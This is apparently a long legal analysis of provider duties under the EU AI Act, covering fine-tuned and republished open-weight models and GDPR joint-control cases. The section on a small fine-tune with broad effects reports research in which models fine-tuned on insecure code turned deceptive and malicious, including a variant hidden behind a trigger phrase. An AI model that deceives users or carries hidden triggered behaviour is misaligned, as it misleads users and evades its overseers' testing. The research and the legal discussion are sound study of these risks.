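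Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed the connection only after users found traces of it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, then put Kimi K2.5's share of Composer 2's total compute at roughly 25%. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot confirmed the connection and described Cursor's access as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

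If the base model accounted for a quarter of the total compute, Cursor added three times the original compute, which is nine times the one-third threshold. Cursor's product page *Composer*, now headed "Cursor is now Grok Build", gives the added share for the successor, Composer 2.5, as 85%, or more than five times the original compute.

Both figures come from Cursor, which may not count compute as the Commission does. The difference could be large because much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's attempts at tasks, and it is debatable whether that "directly" contributes to updating the parameters. But Composer 2 would still be above the threshold if only an eighth of Cursor's added compute counted.

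Composer 2 probably counts as a general-purpose model, although Cursor describes it as specialised in software engineering and could argue otherwise. The Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks competently, and its examples are models that transcribe speech, sharpen images or play chess. Besides coding, Composer 2 answers questions, writes plans and searches the web, and extra training on code is unlikely to have removed the general abilities it inherited from Kimi K2.5. So if Cursor supplies Composer 2 to customers in the EU, it is probably the provider of a general-purpose model, with duties that have applied since the launch.

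Whether Cursor is also the provider of a systemic-risk model depends on Composer 2's total training compute, which Cursor's percentages don't give. The Commission counts the compute used to train the original weights toward a modified model's total. Composer 2's total is about four times that of its base model, Kimi K2.5, so it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. A company can therefore create a systemic-risk model by modifying a model that wasn't one.

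Customers did not know that Composer 2 was a modified model until some of them found the traces, and they could not have worked out the compute ratio without Robinson's statement. Unless companies that modify models report this information themselves, the AI Office will often have to ask them for it.

### Why the Commission set the line so high

The Commission gives several reasons for the threshold in its guidelines. It does not want every modification to create a new provider, and it refers to the Blue Guide, under which only important changes make an existing product count as new. It expects a modification of this size to change a model enough that authorities and companies building on the model need to know. Such a modification will also have used a lot of data, which makes the copyright duties relevant. For systemic-risk models, the Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably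 foresee the effects of so much further training.

The threshold is relative so that the rule applies equally to models of all sizes. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so anyone modifying a large model would reach a fixed threshold with less data.

The European Commission is more open about its concern for the burden on business in its public answers to common questions, where it says it wants "the vast majority of developers" to build on existing models without excessive regulation. This concern is serious because thousands of companies fine-tune models, and most of them are more like the furniture shop than like Cursor.

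These reasons are good grounds for counting a modification above the threshold, but much weaker grounds for excluding one below it. Compute measures how much training a company did, and very little training can change a model a great deal if the data push it in a particular direction.

The standard in the guidelines is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion". A small modification with drastic effects could therefore make its author a provider. The public answers sound firmer, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that fine-tunes below that threshold will naturally rely on the public answers, and the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company that had done so.

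### A small fine-tune with broad effects

The best-known evidence that a little training can change a model a lot comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each, a user asked for code, and the reply gave code with a security hole without mentioning it. Nothing in the data concerned ethics, politics or human beings in general.

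The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice, or deceived the user. On eight open-ended questions the researchers selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

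In the control experiments, a model trained on the same requests with secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The amount of training was the same, so the misalignment depended on what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote them. In another experiment, the bad behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, so ordinary testing could have missed it.

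In June 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, even in a model with half a billion parameters. Betley's group published an expanded version of its study in *Nature* in January 2026. In that version, the rate reached about 50% with GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model.

Betley and colleagues also found the effect, in a weaker form, in an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, training that model on them took about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly 60,000 times less than the lower fixed threshold. Training a model this way would not make anyone its provider under the one-third test.

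It is also unclear whether they would become providers under the broader standard. A model that starts giving malicious advice has not become more general and may be no more capable than before, but it tends to use its abilities differently. This could count as a significant change in systemic risk for a systemic-risk model, but the Commission's wording does not obviously cover it for an ordinary model.

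The researchers deliberately chose harmful training data, so the study does not prove that ordinary fine-tuning is dangerous. The shop's emails would probably be harmless, teaching the chatbot things like how to apologise for late deliveries. But a company could accidentally train a model on harmful data, such as the records of a sales team that routinely misled its customers. Asking the model the same few hundred questions before and after training, and comparing the answers, would catch many such cases at little cost.

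### Compute combined with risk

Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, proposed an alternative in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* in 2025. They sort the technical ways of changing a model and match each with a suitable burden, so a modifier's duties come in tiers instead of all starting at one point. To identify substantial modifications, they combine a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", which assesses whether the change creates new risks or worsens existing ones. A modest fine-tune that removed a model's refusal to help with weapons could then count as substantial, while a long but harmless one might bring only light duties.

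Their risk-based approach fits the evidence on emergent misalignment better than compute alone, but it is harder to apply. A company can calculate compute before it starts training, and two companies will get roughly the same number. Estimating risk takes judgement, and the company making the first estimate would benefit from a low one. The shop would also need to assess its fine-tune to learn that it had almost no duties, which is the burden the Commission wanted to avoid.

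Compute is a better trigger for some duties than for others. An ordinary modifier's duties concern documentation, copyright and the data it used, and the amount of compute is a fair indication of how much data there is to describe. The shop's 30 million tokens of customer emails do not need a public summary. The duties for systemic-risk models concern danger, which compute indicates much less reliably. It would make sense to keep the one-third test for the ordinary duties and add a risk test for modifiers of the most advanced models. There are far fewer of those models, and a company that alters one can reasonably be expected to test the result. California's law on frontier models also relies on compute, so the problem is not limited to Europe.

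### Prompting instead of training

A company can also change what a model does without training it, by writing lengthy standing instructions, giving it documents to consult, or filtering its answers. These methods use no training compute, so they cannot exceed the one-third threshold, however much they change the product.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model because the components they had built around the model had brought out the behaviour.

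Sun and colleagues count only the architecture and trained parameters as the model, so fine-tuning changes the model, while standing instructions belong to the system. This distinction is workable, but it can be arbitrary from a customer's point of view, because a chatbot that gives harmful advice is no safer when the cause is its instructions rather than its training.

In theory, the one-third test therefore gives companies a reason to choose prompting over training. Yew and colleagues mention earlier research that criticises the Act's compute thresholds because companies can game them. In practice the incentive hardly affects most companies, because the model rules give a shop that is 2,600 times below the threshold no reason to avoid fine-tuning. The incentive matters to companies on Cursor's scale, but they are unlikely to get the same result from prompting alone.

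A more promising way for large modifiers to avoid becoming providers is to have the original developer do the training. The European Commission's definition of a downstream modifier excludes anyone acting on the original provider's behalf, and further development by or for that provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Many developers also let customers fine-tune a model through an API, where the customer supplies the data but never receives the weights. Who counts as the modifier then depends on the circumstances, and the Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer could therefore pay for an enormous amount of training and still reasonably argue that the developer modified the model. That result is defensible when the developer inspects the data and tests the modified model, but less so when the API simply trains on whatever the customer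 uploads.

For a smaller company, the choice between prompting and training matters more under the transparency rules, because new training data can make the company the provider of a new system. The email training can therefore make the furniture shop the provider of the chatbot, though not of the model inside it.

### A tiny fine-tune inside a high-risk system

The compute test determines only who provides the *model*. Article 25 and the definition of a substantial modification determine who provides a high-risk *system*, and neither mentions compute.

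Suppose the retailer's hiring system runs on a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters, and the HR department fine-tunes it on 5 million tokens of past applications. That takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/16,000 of the lower fixed threshold, so the retailer does not become a model provider. But if the fine-tuning changes how the system ranks women compared with men, and the vendor did not plan for this in its first assessment, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. From December 2027, it would need a conformity assessment for the whole hiring system.

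The table applies both tests to four cases.

| Change | Provider of the model? | Provider of the system? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop trains its chatbot on 30 million tokens of emails | No | Probably, for the transparency duties |
| The retailer fine-tunes its hiring system on 5 million tokens of applications | No | Yes from December 2027, if the change affects compliance and the vendor did not plan for it |
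| The retailer rewrites the standing instructions of its hiring system | No | On the same conditions |
| Cursor builds Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 | Probably | Yes, of its own programming tool, which is not normally high-risk |

In the second and third rows, prompting has no advantage over training, because the rules for high-risk systems treat both as changes to the system. A new instruction to favour candidates with unbroken careers may affect compliance as much as new training data would.

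A retailer could easily get this wrong, because the Commission assures companies in its public answers that most fine-tuning brings no provider duties. That is true only of the duties for models. A market surveillance authority investigating a hiring system would ask for test results on accuracy and bias, and the retailer could not meet that request by showing that its fine-tuning was thousands of times below the threshold for model duties.

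## Republishing and building on open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further, publish the result under a new name and build products on it, often without contacting the developer. The same weights may pass through several companies this way. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company named on the download page is not always the model's legal provider.

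### DeepSeek's model under Perplexity's name

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and resell the model if they keep the copyright notice. When asked about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, R1 often refused to answer or repeated the Chinese government's position. A month later Perplexity, an American company with an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer such questions. Perplexity said that human experts had identified about 300 censored topics, that it had trained the model on about 40,000 prompts in several languages, and that the model reasoned as well as before. It published the weights under the MIT licence on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models.

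DeepSeek is the provider of R1. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market when its developer first uploads it to a public repository for download in the EU, even if the download is free.

Perplexity's status is less clear. Read literally, Article 3(3) might make Perplexity a provider, because it developed an altered version of R1 and published it under its own name. The Commission's one-third test suggests that it is not one. R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the Commission's approximation, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each of Perplexity's 40,000 examples had 2,000 tokens, its further training took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 60,000 times less than a third of the original compute.

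R1 1776, Perplexity's fine-tuned version of DeepSeek's R1, has no provider of its own, which is normal for a fine-tuned model. DeepSeek will have to publish a summary of the content it used to train R1, but nobody has to document what Perplexity changed.

The gap does little harm here because Perplexity explained its changes voluntarily. But another company could use the same small amount of training to make a model repeat a government's position on 300 topics, then publish it under a neutral name. It wouldn't have to provide documentation either. A change in political slant is hardly a change in generality or capabilities, so the broader standard behind the one-third test wouldn't obviously cover it.

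A company that builds a product on R1 1776 is the provider of the resulting AI system. This applies to Perplexity when it puts the model into its search engine, and to any other company that downloads the weights and supplies a chatbot under its own name.

| What someone does | Role under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek uploads R1 | Provider of the model |
| Perplexity trains it further and uploads R1 1776 | Downstream modifier, not a provider |
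| A third company re-uploads either model unchanged | Not a provider, since it has developed nothing |
| Perplexity or another company builds a product on R1 1776 | Provider of the AI system |
| Hugging Face hosts the files | Not a provider |

Many republished models are *quantised* copies, which store the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Quantising a model takes almost no training compute, so it doesn't make anyone a provider. Merging is harder to classify. A developer can average the weights of two models of the same shape on an ordinary computer, and the result may combine the abilities of both. The Commission counts the compute that went into all the weights towards the merged model's cumulative compute, but it doesn't say whether the second model's compute also counts as compute "used for the modification". If it does, the compute for merging two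 equally large models would be three times the one-third threshold.

### What the hosting site is responsible for

According to an example in the guidelines, if one company develops a model and uploads it to a repository that another company runs, the developer is the provider. Hugging Face is therefore responsible as a model provider only for the models it develops itself. It is also not a distributor of the models it hosts, because the Act defines distributors as companies that make AI systems, rather than models, available.

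Hugging Face also hosts small applications, called Spaces, that users build around models. Some of these are AI systems, and Hugging Face could be their distributor if running them counts as making them available on the market. The guidelines cover only models, so they don't address this question.

Article 2(5) of the AI Act does not change the liability rules for online intermediaries in the EU's Digital Services Act. Under those rules, a host is not liable for illegal material that its users store, provided it does not know about the material and acts quickly once it does. A site that ignored a precise and credible notice about an unlawful model would therefore risk liability as a host, but it would not have to write the model's technical documentation.

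Owning a hosting site does not change who a model's provider is. Nvidia, which publishes its own open-weight models, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Nvidia will still be the provider of only its own models.

### Llama 4 and the excluded market

Some developers try to keep their models out of Europe by licence. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence to multimodal models (ones that handle images as well as text) from people domiciled in the EU and companies with a principal place of business there. The two Llama 4 models Meta published in April 2025, Scout and Maverick, are both multimodal, so a German company has no right to use either. But the restriction "does not apply to end users of a product or service" that contains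 them.

The Commission has a rule for models that reach Europe indirectly:

1. A developer supplies a model to another company outside the EU.
2. That company builds the model into an AI system and supplies the system in the EU.
3. The model then counts as placed on the EU market, and the developer is its provider.
4. However, if the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company that built the system is the model's provider instead. The exclusion must extend to building the model into systems meant for the EU.

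Meta's wording doesn't seem to meet the fourth condition, because its restriction depends on where the licensee is based, while the Commission's exception depends on where the model is distributed and used. A software company in Texas can build Llama 4 into a photo-captioning app and sell the app in Spain, and Meta's sentence about end users clearly covers this case. Meta has therefore allowed its models to be built into systems for the EU market, and it remains the models' provider when the app goes on sale there.

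The result is less certain if an EU company, such as the furniture shop, builds its chatbot on Llama 4 without a licence. The exception requires an exclusion of the EU market, and Meta has excluded only one group of licensees from that market. Meta could still argue that the shop should answer for the model, because Meta has excluded exactly this use. But if a partial exclusion were enough, Meta would be the provider of Llama 4 in the Texan app, while the shop would be the provider of the same model in its chatbot. The text of the guidelines favours treating Meta as the provider in both cases, though it seems harsh to make Meta answer for a use it has forbidden. The shop would have a more immediate problem with copyright, since it has no licence.

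When a developer puts its own model into its own system and supplies that system in the EU, the model counts as placed on the market. This applies to Llama 4 if Meta's assistant runs on it in the EU, regardless of the licence terms for other companies.

Tencent, another Chinese company, has used wording much closer to what the Commission asks for. Its community licence for several Hunyuan models forbids use and distribution outside a defined territory, which excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. European users can still download the models if Tencent uploads them to a public site without blocking those users. The Commission counts an upload for direct download in the EU as placing on the market, and it does not say whether a licence term is enough to keep an upload from counting. A developer that also blocked downloads from the EU would have a much better claim to have excluded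 the EU market.

### What the exclusion does to the customer

If the shop builds its chatbot on a model whose developer has properly excluded the EU, the shop becomes the provider of the whole model, even if it has not changed any parameters. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to its modification, so it doesn't help a shop that has modified nothing. The shop would have to write technical documentation about a training process it never saw, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of somebody else's training data. The open-source exemptions would not apply, because a licence that bars use in the EU is not a free and open-source licence.

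In practice these duties amount to a ban unless the developer hands over the information. A company that knew this would choose a different model, which may be what the Commission wants. Its stated aim is for all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply with the Act, and without the exception an excluded model could be used there with no provider. The rule also protects developers who have honestly tried to stay out of Europe.

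The legal basis for treating the shop as a provider is weaker. Under Article 3(3), a provider has to develop a model or have one developed, and the shop has done neither. The guidelines are not binding, and a company facing a fine could argue before the Court of Justice that the definition does not support the Commission's position. The Commission would probably answer that the Act's purpose requires somebody to be responsible. That is a reasonable argument for filling a gap in a product rule, but a less convincing one for imposing fines.

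The shop could also miss the exclusion, which would be in the licence or the use policy. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the company that builds the system takes on the provider's role if the developer has clearly excluded such use, so a careful customer would read the terms before building anything.

### A developer that ignores Europe

Many developers outside the EU probably neither exclude the European market nor appoint an authorised representative there. Article 54 requires non-EU providers to appoint one before they place a model on the EU market. The representative keeps the model's documentation and deals with the AI Office.

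In that case the developer is still the provider. It is in breach of Article 54 unless an exemption applies, but the breach does not pass to its customers. The shop remains responsible only for its chatbot. For customers, then, a developer that ignores European law is legally safer than one that openly excludes Europe. The Commission does not discuss this strange incentive.

Customers are still exposed in practice. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. A fine is hard to collect from a company with no office, staff or bank account in the EU. An order restricting or withdrawing the model works better, but it also affects everyone who has built on it. The shop could lose the model behind its chatbot because of a breach it did not commit.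 It may also lack the information that a compliant developer would have supplied, which matters more if its product is high-risk.

The AI Office seems in no hurry to use these powers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises official answers in which the Office says it has relied mainly on technical dialogue with companies and expects to use formal powers where dialogue is not enough. But a developer with no representative has nobody for the Office to talk to, so such developers may be among the first to face formal measures. Mätzler infers from the first requests for information that the Office expects providers to have appointed a representative by now. His firm acts as a representative for model providers, so he stands to benefit from this view, but Article 54 supports his inference. The Office has also opened a reporting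 channel for companies that build on other people's models, so the shop could at least complain.

A developer's compliance deadline depends on when its model first reached the EU. R1 and Llama 4 were available there before 2 August 2025, so their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a model first enters the EU inside another company's product, it counts as placed on the market only when that product is. A foreign developer could therefore have immediate duties for a 2024 model if a customer first brought it to the EU in a product launched in 2026.

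### Which open models are exempt

The Act has three exemptions for open-source releases, and they cover less than their reputation suggests.

| Provision | What it covers | What falls away | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | AI systems under a free and open-source licence | The rest of the Act | Rules on prohibited practices, high-risk systems and transparency |
| Article 53(2) | General-purpose models without systemic risk | Technical documents for the AI Office, and information for companies that build on the model | Copyright policy and public summary of training content |
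| Article 54(6) | The same models, from developers outside the EU | The representative in the EU | Copyright policy and public summary of training content |

Under Article 2(12), a free, open-source chatbot must still tell users that it is an AI system, and a CV-ranking tool released the same way can still be high-risk.

The model exemptions depend first on the licence. It must allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The European Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

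- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on distributing the model or parts of it;
- a need for extra permission once a company exceeds a certain number of users;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A licence may require credit to the author, or require people who pass the model on to use the same terms. It may also contain proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. The MIT licence on R1 meets these conditions. Meta's Llama 4 licence does not, because companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Its exclusion of EU companies would also disqualify it. Meta must therefore provide the full set of documents, even though it calls Llama open source.

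The developer must also not charge for the model. The Commission counts a developer as charging if it makes the model free for academic use but paid for commercial use, requires a support contract, or hosts the model only on its own website and visitors must pay or see paid advertisements. Optional paid extras are allowed, so DeepSeek can sell access to R1 through an API without losing the exemption for the weights. Transactions between microenterprises don't count as charging.

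The Commission also treats a developer as charging for a model if people must hand over personal data to get it, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain. Many developers on Hugging Face "gate" their models by requiring users to submit a name and email address before downloading. A developer who passes those addresses to its sales team could lose the exemption even if it charges no money for the model.

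Under the rule on advertisements, if Hugging Face carried paid advertising after the purchase and Nvidia published a model only there, the Commission might regard the site as Nvidia's own platform. Other uploaders would not have this problem, since they don't own the site.

The exemption does not pass automatically to downstream companies. Some open-source licences, such as the MIT licence, let others publish modified versions on closed terms, but a company that does so cannot claim to have released an open model. Cursor sells Composer 2, its modified version of Kimi K2.5, as part of its own product, and could not rely on the openness of Kimi K2.5 to avoid documenting its changes.

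Two duties remain because published weights reveal little about where the training data came from. The developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining, and must publish a summary of the training content. If R1 has no systemic risk, DeepSeek would have to meet these two duties for it by August 2027 but would not need to appoint a representative.

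An open-weight model loses both exemptions if it poses systemic risk. Its developer must then provide the documentation, appoint a representative if it is outside the EU, and meet all the safety duties, however permissive the licence. Training DeepSeek's base model took about a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes such risk, not counting the extra training that turned it into R1. A larger successor could easily exceed that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria that include how many businesses and people use it, so an open model could lose its exemptions by becoming popular. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, by which time thousands of people may already have copies.

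### What publishers write about the Act

It is hard to tell whether people who publish models know any of this, but one study offers some evidence. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the public repositories on Hugging Face created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine model providers. The search covered the cards (descriptions that accompany each repository), user discussions and developers' notes on changes for about 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces.

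A text search for the Act's name, number and abbreviation found 3,332 records. Two people labelled each one independently and agreed 96% of the time. They discarded more than half, mostly because "AIA" meant something else, such as the code for the Arosi language. This left 1,394 cards out of about 4.2 million (0.033%), along with 41 discussions and 132 change notes.

About 1,130 of the 1,394 cards contained a statement on compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or two. Some owners claimed to comply, and others said compliance was the user's responsibility. Few explained how anyone had complied. The owners of nine cards argued that the Act did not apply. One treated 10²³ FLOP as a threshold in the Act itself, although it comes only from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. In the discussions, users alleged a violation in 15 threads, but one user had opened ten of them, and other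 people reported that user for spam in three.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the gap between published resources and documented compliance requires immediate action, but their numbers do not quite support this. Most of the 3 million models are presumably small or narrow, or lightly modified versions of someone else's, and their publishers don't have to provide model documentation. The study would count R1 1776 as a silent repository if its card did not mention the Act, though Perplexity has no duty to mention it. A publisher can also post a proper training summary without naming the Act. The researchers acknowledge this last point, and also that they searched only English text and left out gated and private repositories. A more useful figure, which nobody seems to have calculated yet, would be the share of models with a published training summary among those whose publishers are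 legally required to provide one.

In one earlier study that the researchers cite, only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. A model with no licence at all cannot qualify for the open-source exemptions, because copyright law by default gives nobody permission to copy or change it. A developer who relies on the exemptions because a model is free to download may therefore be wrong.

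The researchers want Hugging Face to check repositories automatically, much as the code-hosting site GitHub warns developers about insecure components, and to offer templates for the missing documents. They add that the platform may itself face legal risk if its users break the law, though that risk is limited and would come from its role as a host. The better reason for such a check is that one website can remind a million publishers more easily than the AI Office can. The check would have to take account of training compute and licence terms, though, or it would warn most of those publishers about duties they don't have.

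### Does releasing a model give up control?

Developers of open models often argue that they should not be responsible for what happens after release, because they can't withdraw or correct copies and usually don't know who has them. DeepSeek could not have stopped Perplexity from training R1 to drop its built-in refusals, and DeepSeek's licence had already permitted the change. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a notice in which the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, withdrew them partly in anticipation of the AI Act. The owner could stop offering the files but couldn't delete the copies on other people's computers.

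The reply is that the developer chose to publish the weights, and being unable to predict how others will use them is a reason for caution. Before release, it can test the model, including by fine-tuning it to see how easily the safeguards can be removed. It can also start with access through an API, where it can still monitor for misuse and fix faults, or withhold the weights altogether.

Which argument is stronger depends on the duty. The copyright policy and the training summary concern what the developer did before release, and the developer knows those facts better than anyone. Losing control of the weights doesn't excuse it from these duties, and the Act rightly keeps them for open models. The same reasoning applies to evaluating a very capable model before publishing it.

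Losing control of the weights makes it harder to carry out duties that continue after release. The provider of a systemic-risk model must reduce risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protecting weights against theft makes no sense once anyone can download them. Reducing risk is also very difficult, because a corrected version doesn't replace copies people have already downloaded. The Act still imposes these duties in full on providers of open models. A developer can partly meet some of them by following public reports of misuse and publishing warnings or better safeguards for those who want them. Where it can do nothing more after release, only earlier precautions can help, so the AI Office would do best to ask what the developer knew and tested before releasing the model.

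It is harder to say how much a developer should have foreseen. The Commission holds that the original provider of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee the effects of a modification above the one-third threshold, which suggests it expects the provider to foresee the effects of smaller ones. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 training examples to make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to those examples, and few developers would have predicted that in 2024. Developers could test for it now, since repeating such an experiment costs very little, but they can't try every dataset that someone might use.

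This leaves a gap when a company makes a small but dangerous change to a powerful open model and publishes the result. The company knows what it changed and could have tested the outcome, but its change falls far below the one-third threshold, so it owes no model duties. The original developer owes duties but may never hear of the new version. The hosting site can remove the model within minutes, but the Act gives the site no role, so in practice removal will depend on someone sending it a notice.

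## A "Like" button on a shop's website

A company can take on legal duties for someone else's software without renaming it, changing it or giving it a new purpose. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, adding the software to a website can be enough. In the leading case, about a clothing shop with a Facebook "Like" button on its website, the Court of Justice (CJEU) held both companies responsible, each for the stages of data use that it influenced. Article 25 of the AI Act instead moves the maker's duties to another company. The GDPR's duties already apply, unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules.

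### Who counts as a controller

The GDPR places most of its duties on the *controller*. Article 4(7) defines this as the person or body that, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means of the processing of personal data", meaning why and how the data is used. Processing covers almost anything done with data, including collecting, sending, storing and deleting it. Companies that decide the purposes and means together are *joint controllers* under Article 26. A *processor* only handles data on a controller's behalf, and becomes a controller itself if it starts deciding the purposes.

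A controller needs a lawful ground for using the data, such as consent or a legitimate interest. It must tell people what it does with their data, keep the data secure and answer requests for access or deletion.

Companies can't choose their role by writing it into a contract. Korpisaari (2026) writes in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* that a company's actual influence over the purposes and means of processing the data is decisive. The people whose data are processed haven't signed the contract and usually can't see it, so if it settled the companies' roles, companies could use it to escape duties they owe to those people. A contract can still be evidence of a company's role, because its terms may show who is entitled to do what with the data.

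### What the clothing shop did

Fashion ID, a German online retailer, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. When a page with the button loaded, the visitor's browser fetched the button directly from Facebook's server, sending Facebook the visitor's IP address and technical details about the browser. This happened even if the visitor never clicked the button and had no Facebook account. Visitors apparently did not know about it.

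A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued because Fashion ID had neither asked visitors for consent nor informed them. Fashion ID replied that it had no influence over what the browser sent or what Facebook did with it. In the CJEU's *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (2019), the judges accepted the second half of that defence but not the first. Subject to checks by the German court, they reasoned as follows:

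1. Processing can consist of several operations, and a company may be a controller for some of them and not for others.
2. Fashion ID helped to decide the means. It embedded the button knowing that it collected and sent visitors' data, and without the button Facebook would not have received them.
3. Fashion ID helped to decide the purposes. The button gave its goods more publicity on Facebook, and in return Facebook got data for its own commercial use.
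4. It makes no difference that Fashion ID never saw the data.

The two companies were therefore joint controllers for collecting the data and transmitting them to Facebook. Fashion ID was not a controller for anything Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it seemed impossible that the shop decided the purposes or means of that later processing. The CJEU left open whether national law might make the shop liable for those later stages on some other basis.

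The shop's duties follow the same line:

- It must tell visitors, at the moment of collection, about the collection and transmission.
- If the lawful ground is consent, the shop must obtain it, not Facebook, because the visit to the shop's page starts the processing and consent has to come first.
- If the ground is a legitimate interest, the shop and Facebook each need one of their own.

Consumer associations may also enforce these duties in court if national law lets them, so a website operator can be sued even if the data protection authority takes no action.

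The CJEU decided the case under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. The GDPR's definition of a controller is essentially the same, and the Court has continued to rely on *Fashion ID* in GDPR cases.

### A Facebook page and notes from the doorstep

The idea that a company can be responsible for data it never sees came from two 2018 judgments. The first concerned Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company with a "fan page" on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices that stayed active for two years. Facebook also gave the company free, anonymous statistics about its visitors, on terms the company could not negotiate. In 2011 the regional data protection authority ordered the company to take the page down because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. Two German courts sided with the company.

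In *Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein v Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein GmbH* (2018), the CJEU said that merely using a social network does not make someone a joint controller. But Wirtschaftsakademie had created a Facebook page, which gave Facebook the opportunity to place cookies on visitors' devices. Wirtschaftsakademie could also choose criteria for the visitor statistics, for example by asking Facebook for figures on age, occupation or shopping habits. The court held that setting these parameters made it a joint controller, and that using the platform on Facebook's terms did not excuse it.

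Disputes over fan pages continued after the ruling. In 2023 Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, prohibited the federal government from running its Facebook page. According to the BfDI's *Judgment issued in fan pages case* (2025), a Cologne court annulled that order in July 2025, and the commissioner was considering an appeal. One question before the court was whether the government shared responsibility with Facebook's owner, Meta.

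A month after the fan-page ruling, the CJEU decided *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), a Finnish case about Jehovah's Witnesses. Members preaching door to door noted people's names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances without their knowledge, as a memory aid for later visits. The religious community said it did not require the notes and did not know what was in them. But it assigned areas to preachers, kept records of their work and had published guidelines on note-taking. It also knew in general terms that members collected data to spread its faith.

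The CJEU held that a community that organises, coordinates and encourages such preaching can be a joint controller with its members, even if it has no access to their notes and nobody proves that it gave written instructions. An organisation therefore can't avoid joint control just by leaving its members' methods unwritten. The case is a useful comparison for employers whose recruiters gradually start ranking applicants with a chatbot, because the court gave more weight to general knowledge and encouragement than to a formal decision.

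### A standard for recording consent

IAB Europe, an association for the online advertising industry, designed a framework that websites and advertisers use to record whether a visitor has agreed to targeted advertising. The framework stores the visitor's choices as a string of characters. IAB Europe does not run the websites that collect people's data. The Belgian data protection authority fined the association €250,000 in 2022 (Kristensen, Keustermans and colleagues, 2024, *EU Court of Justice Confirms Earlier Case Law*).

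The CJEU held in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024) that the consent string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. IAB Europe is a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so determines, with its members, why and how it happens. Its framework had binding technical rules and detailed rules on storing and passing on the consent data. Again, the association did not need access to the data to be a joint controller. Its responsibility does not automatically extend to what websites and advertisers then do with people's preferences.

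The case went back to Brussels, where the Market Court decided it on 14 May 2025. According to Lexgo's legal news article *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025), the court annulled the authority's decision and replaced it with its own, confirming joint control and imposing the same fine but narrowing the association's role.

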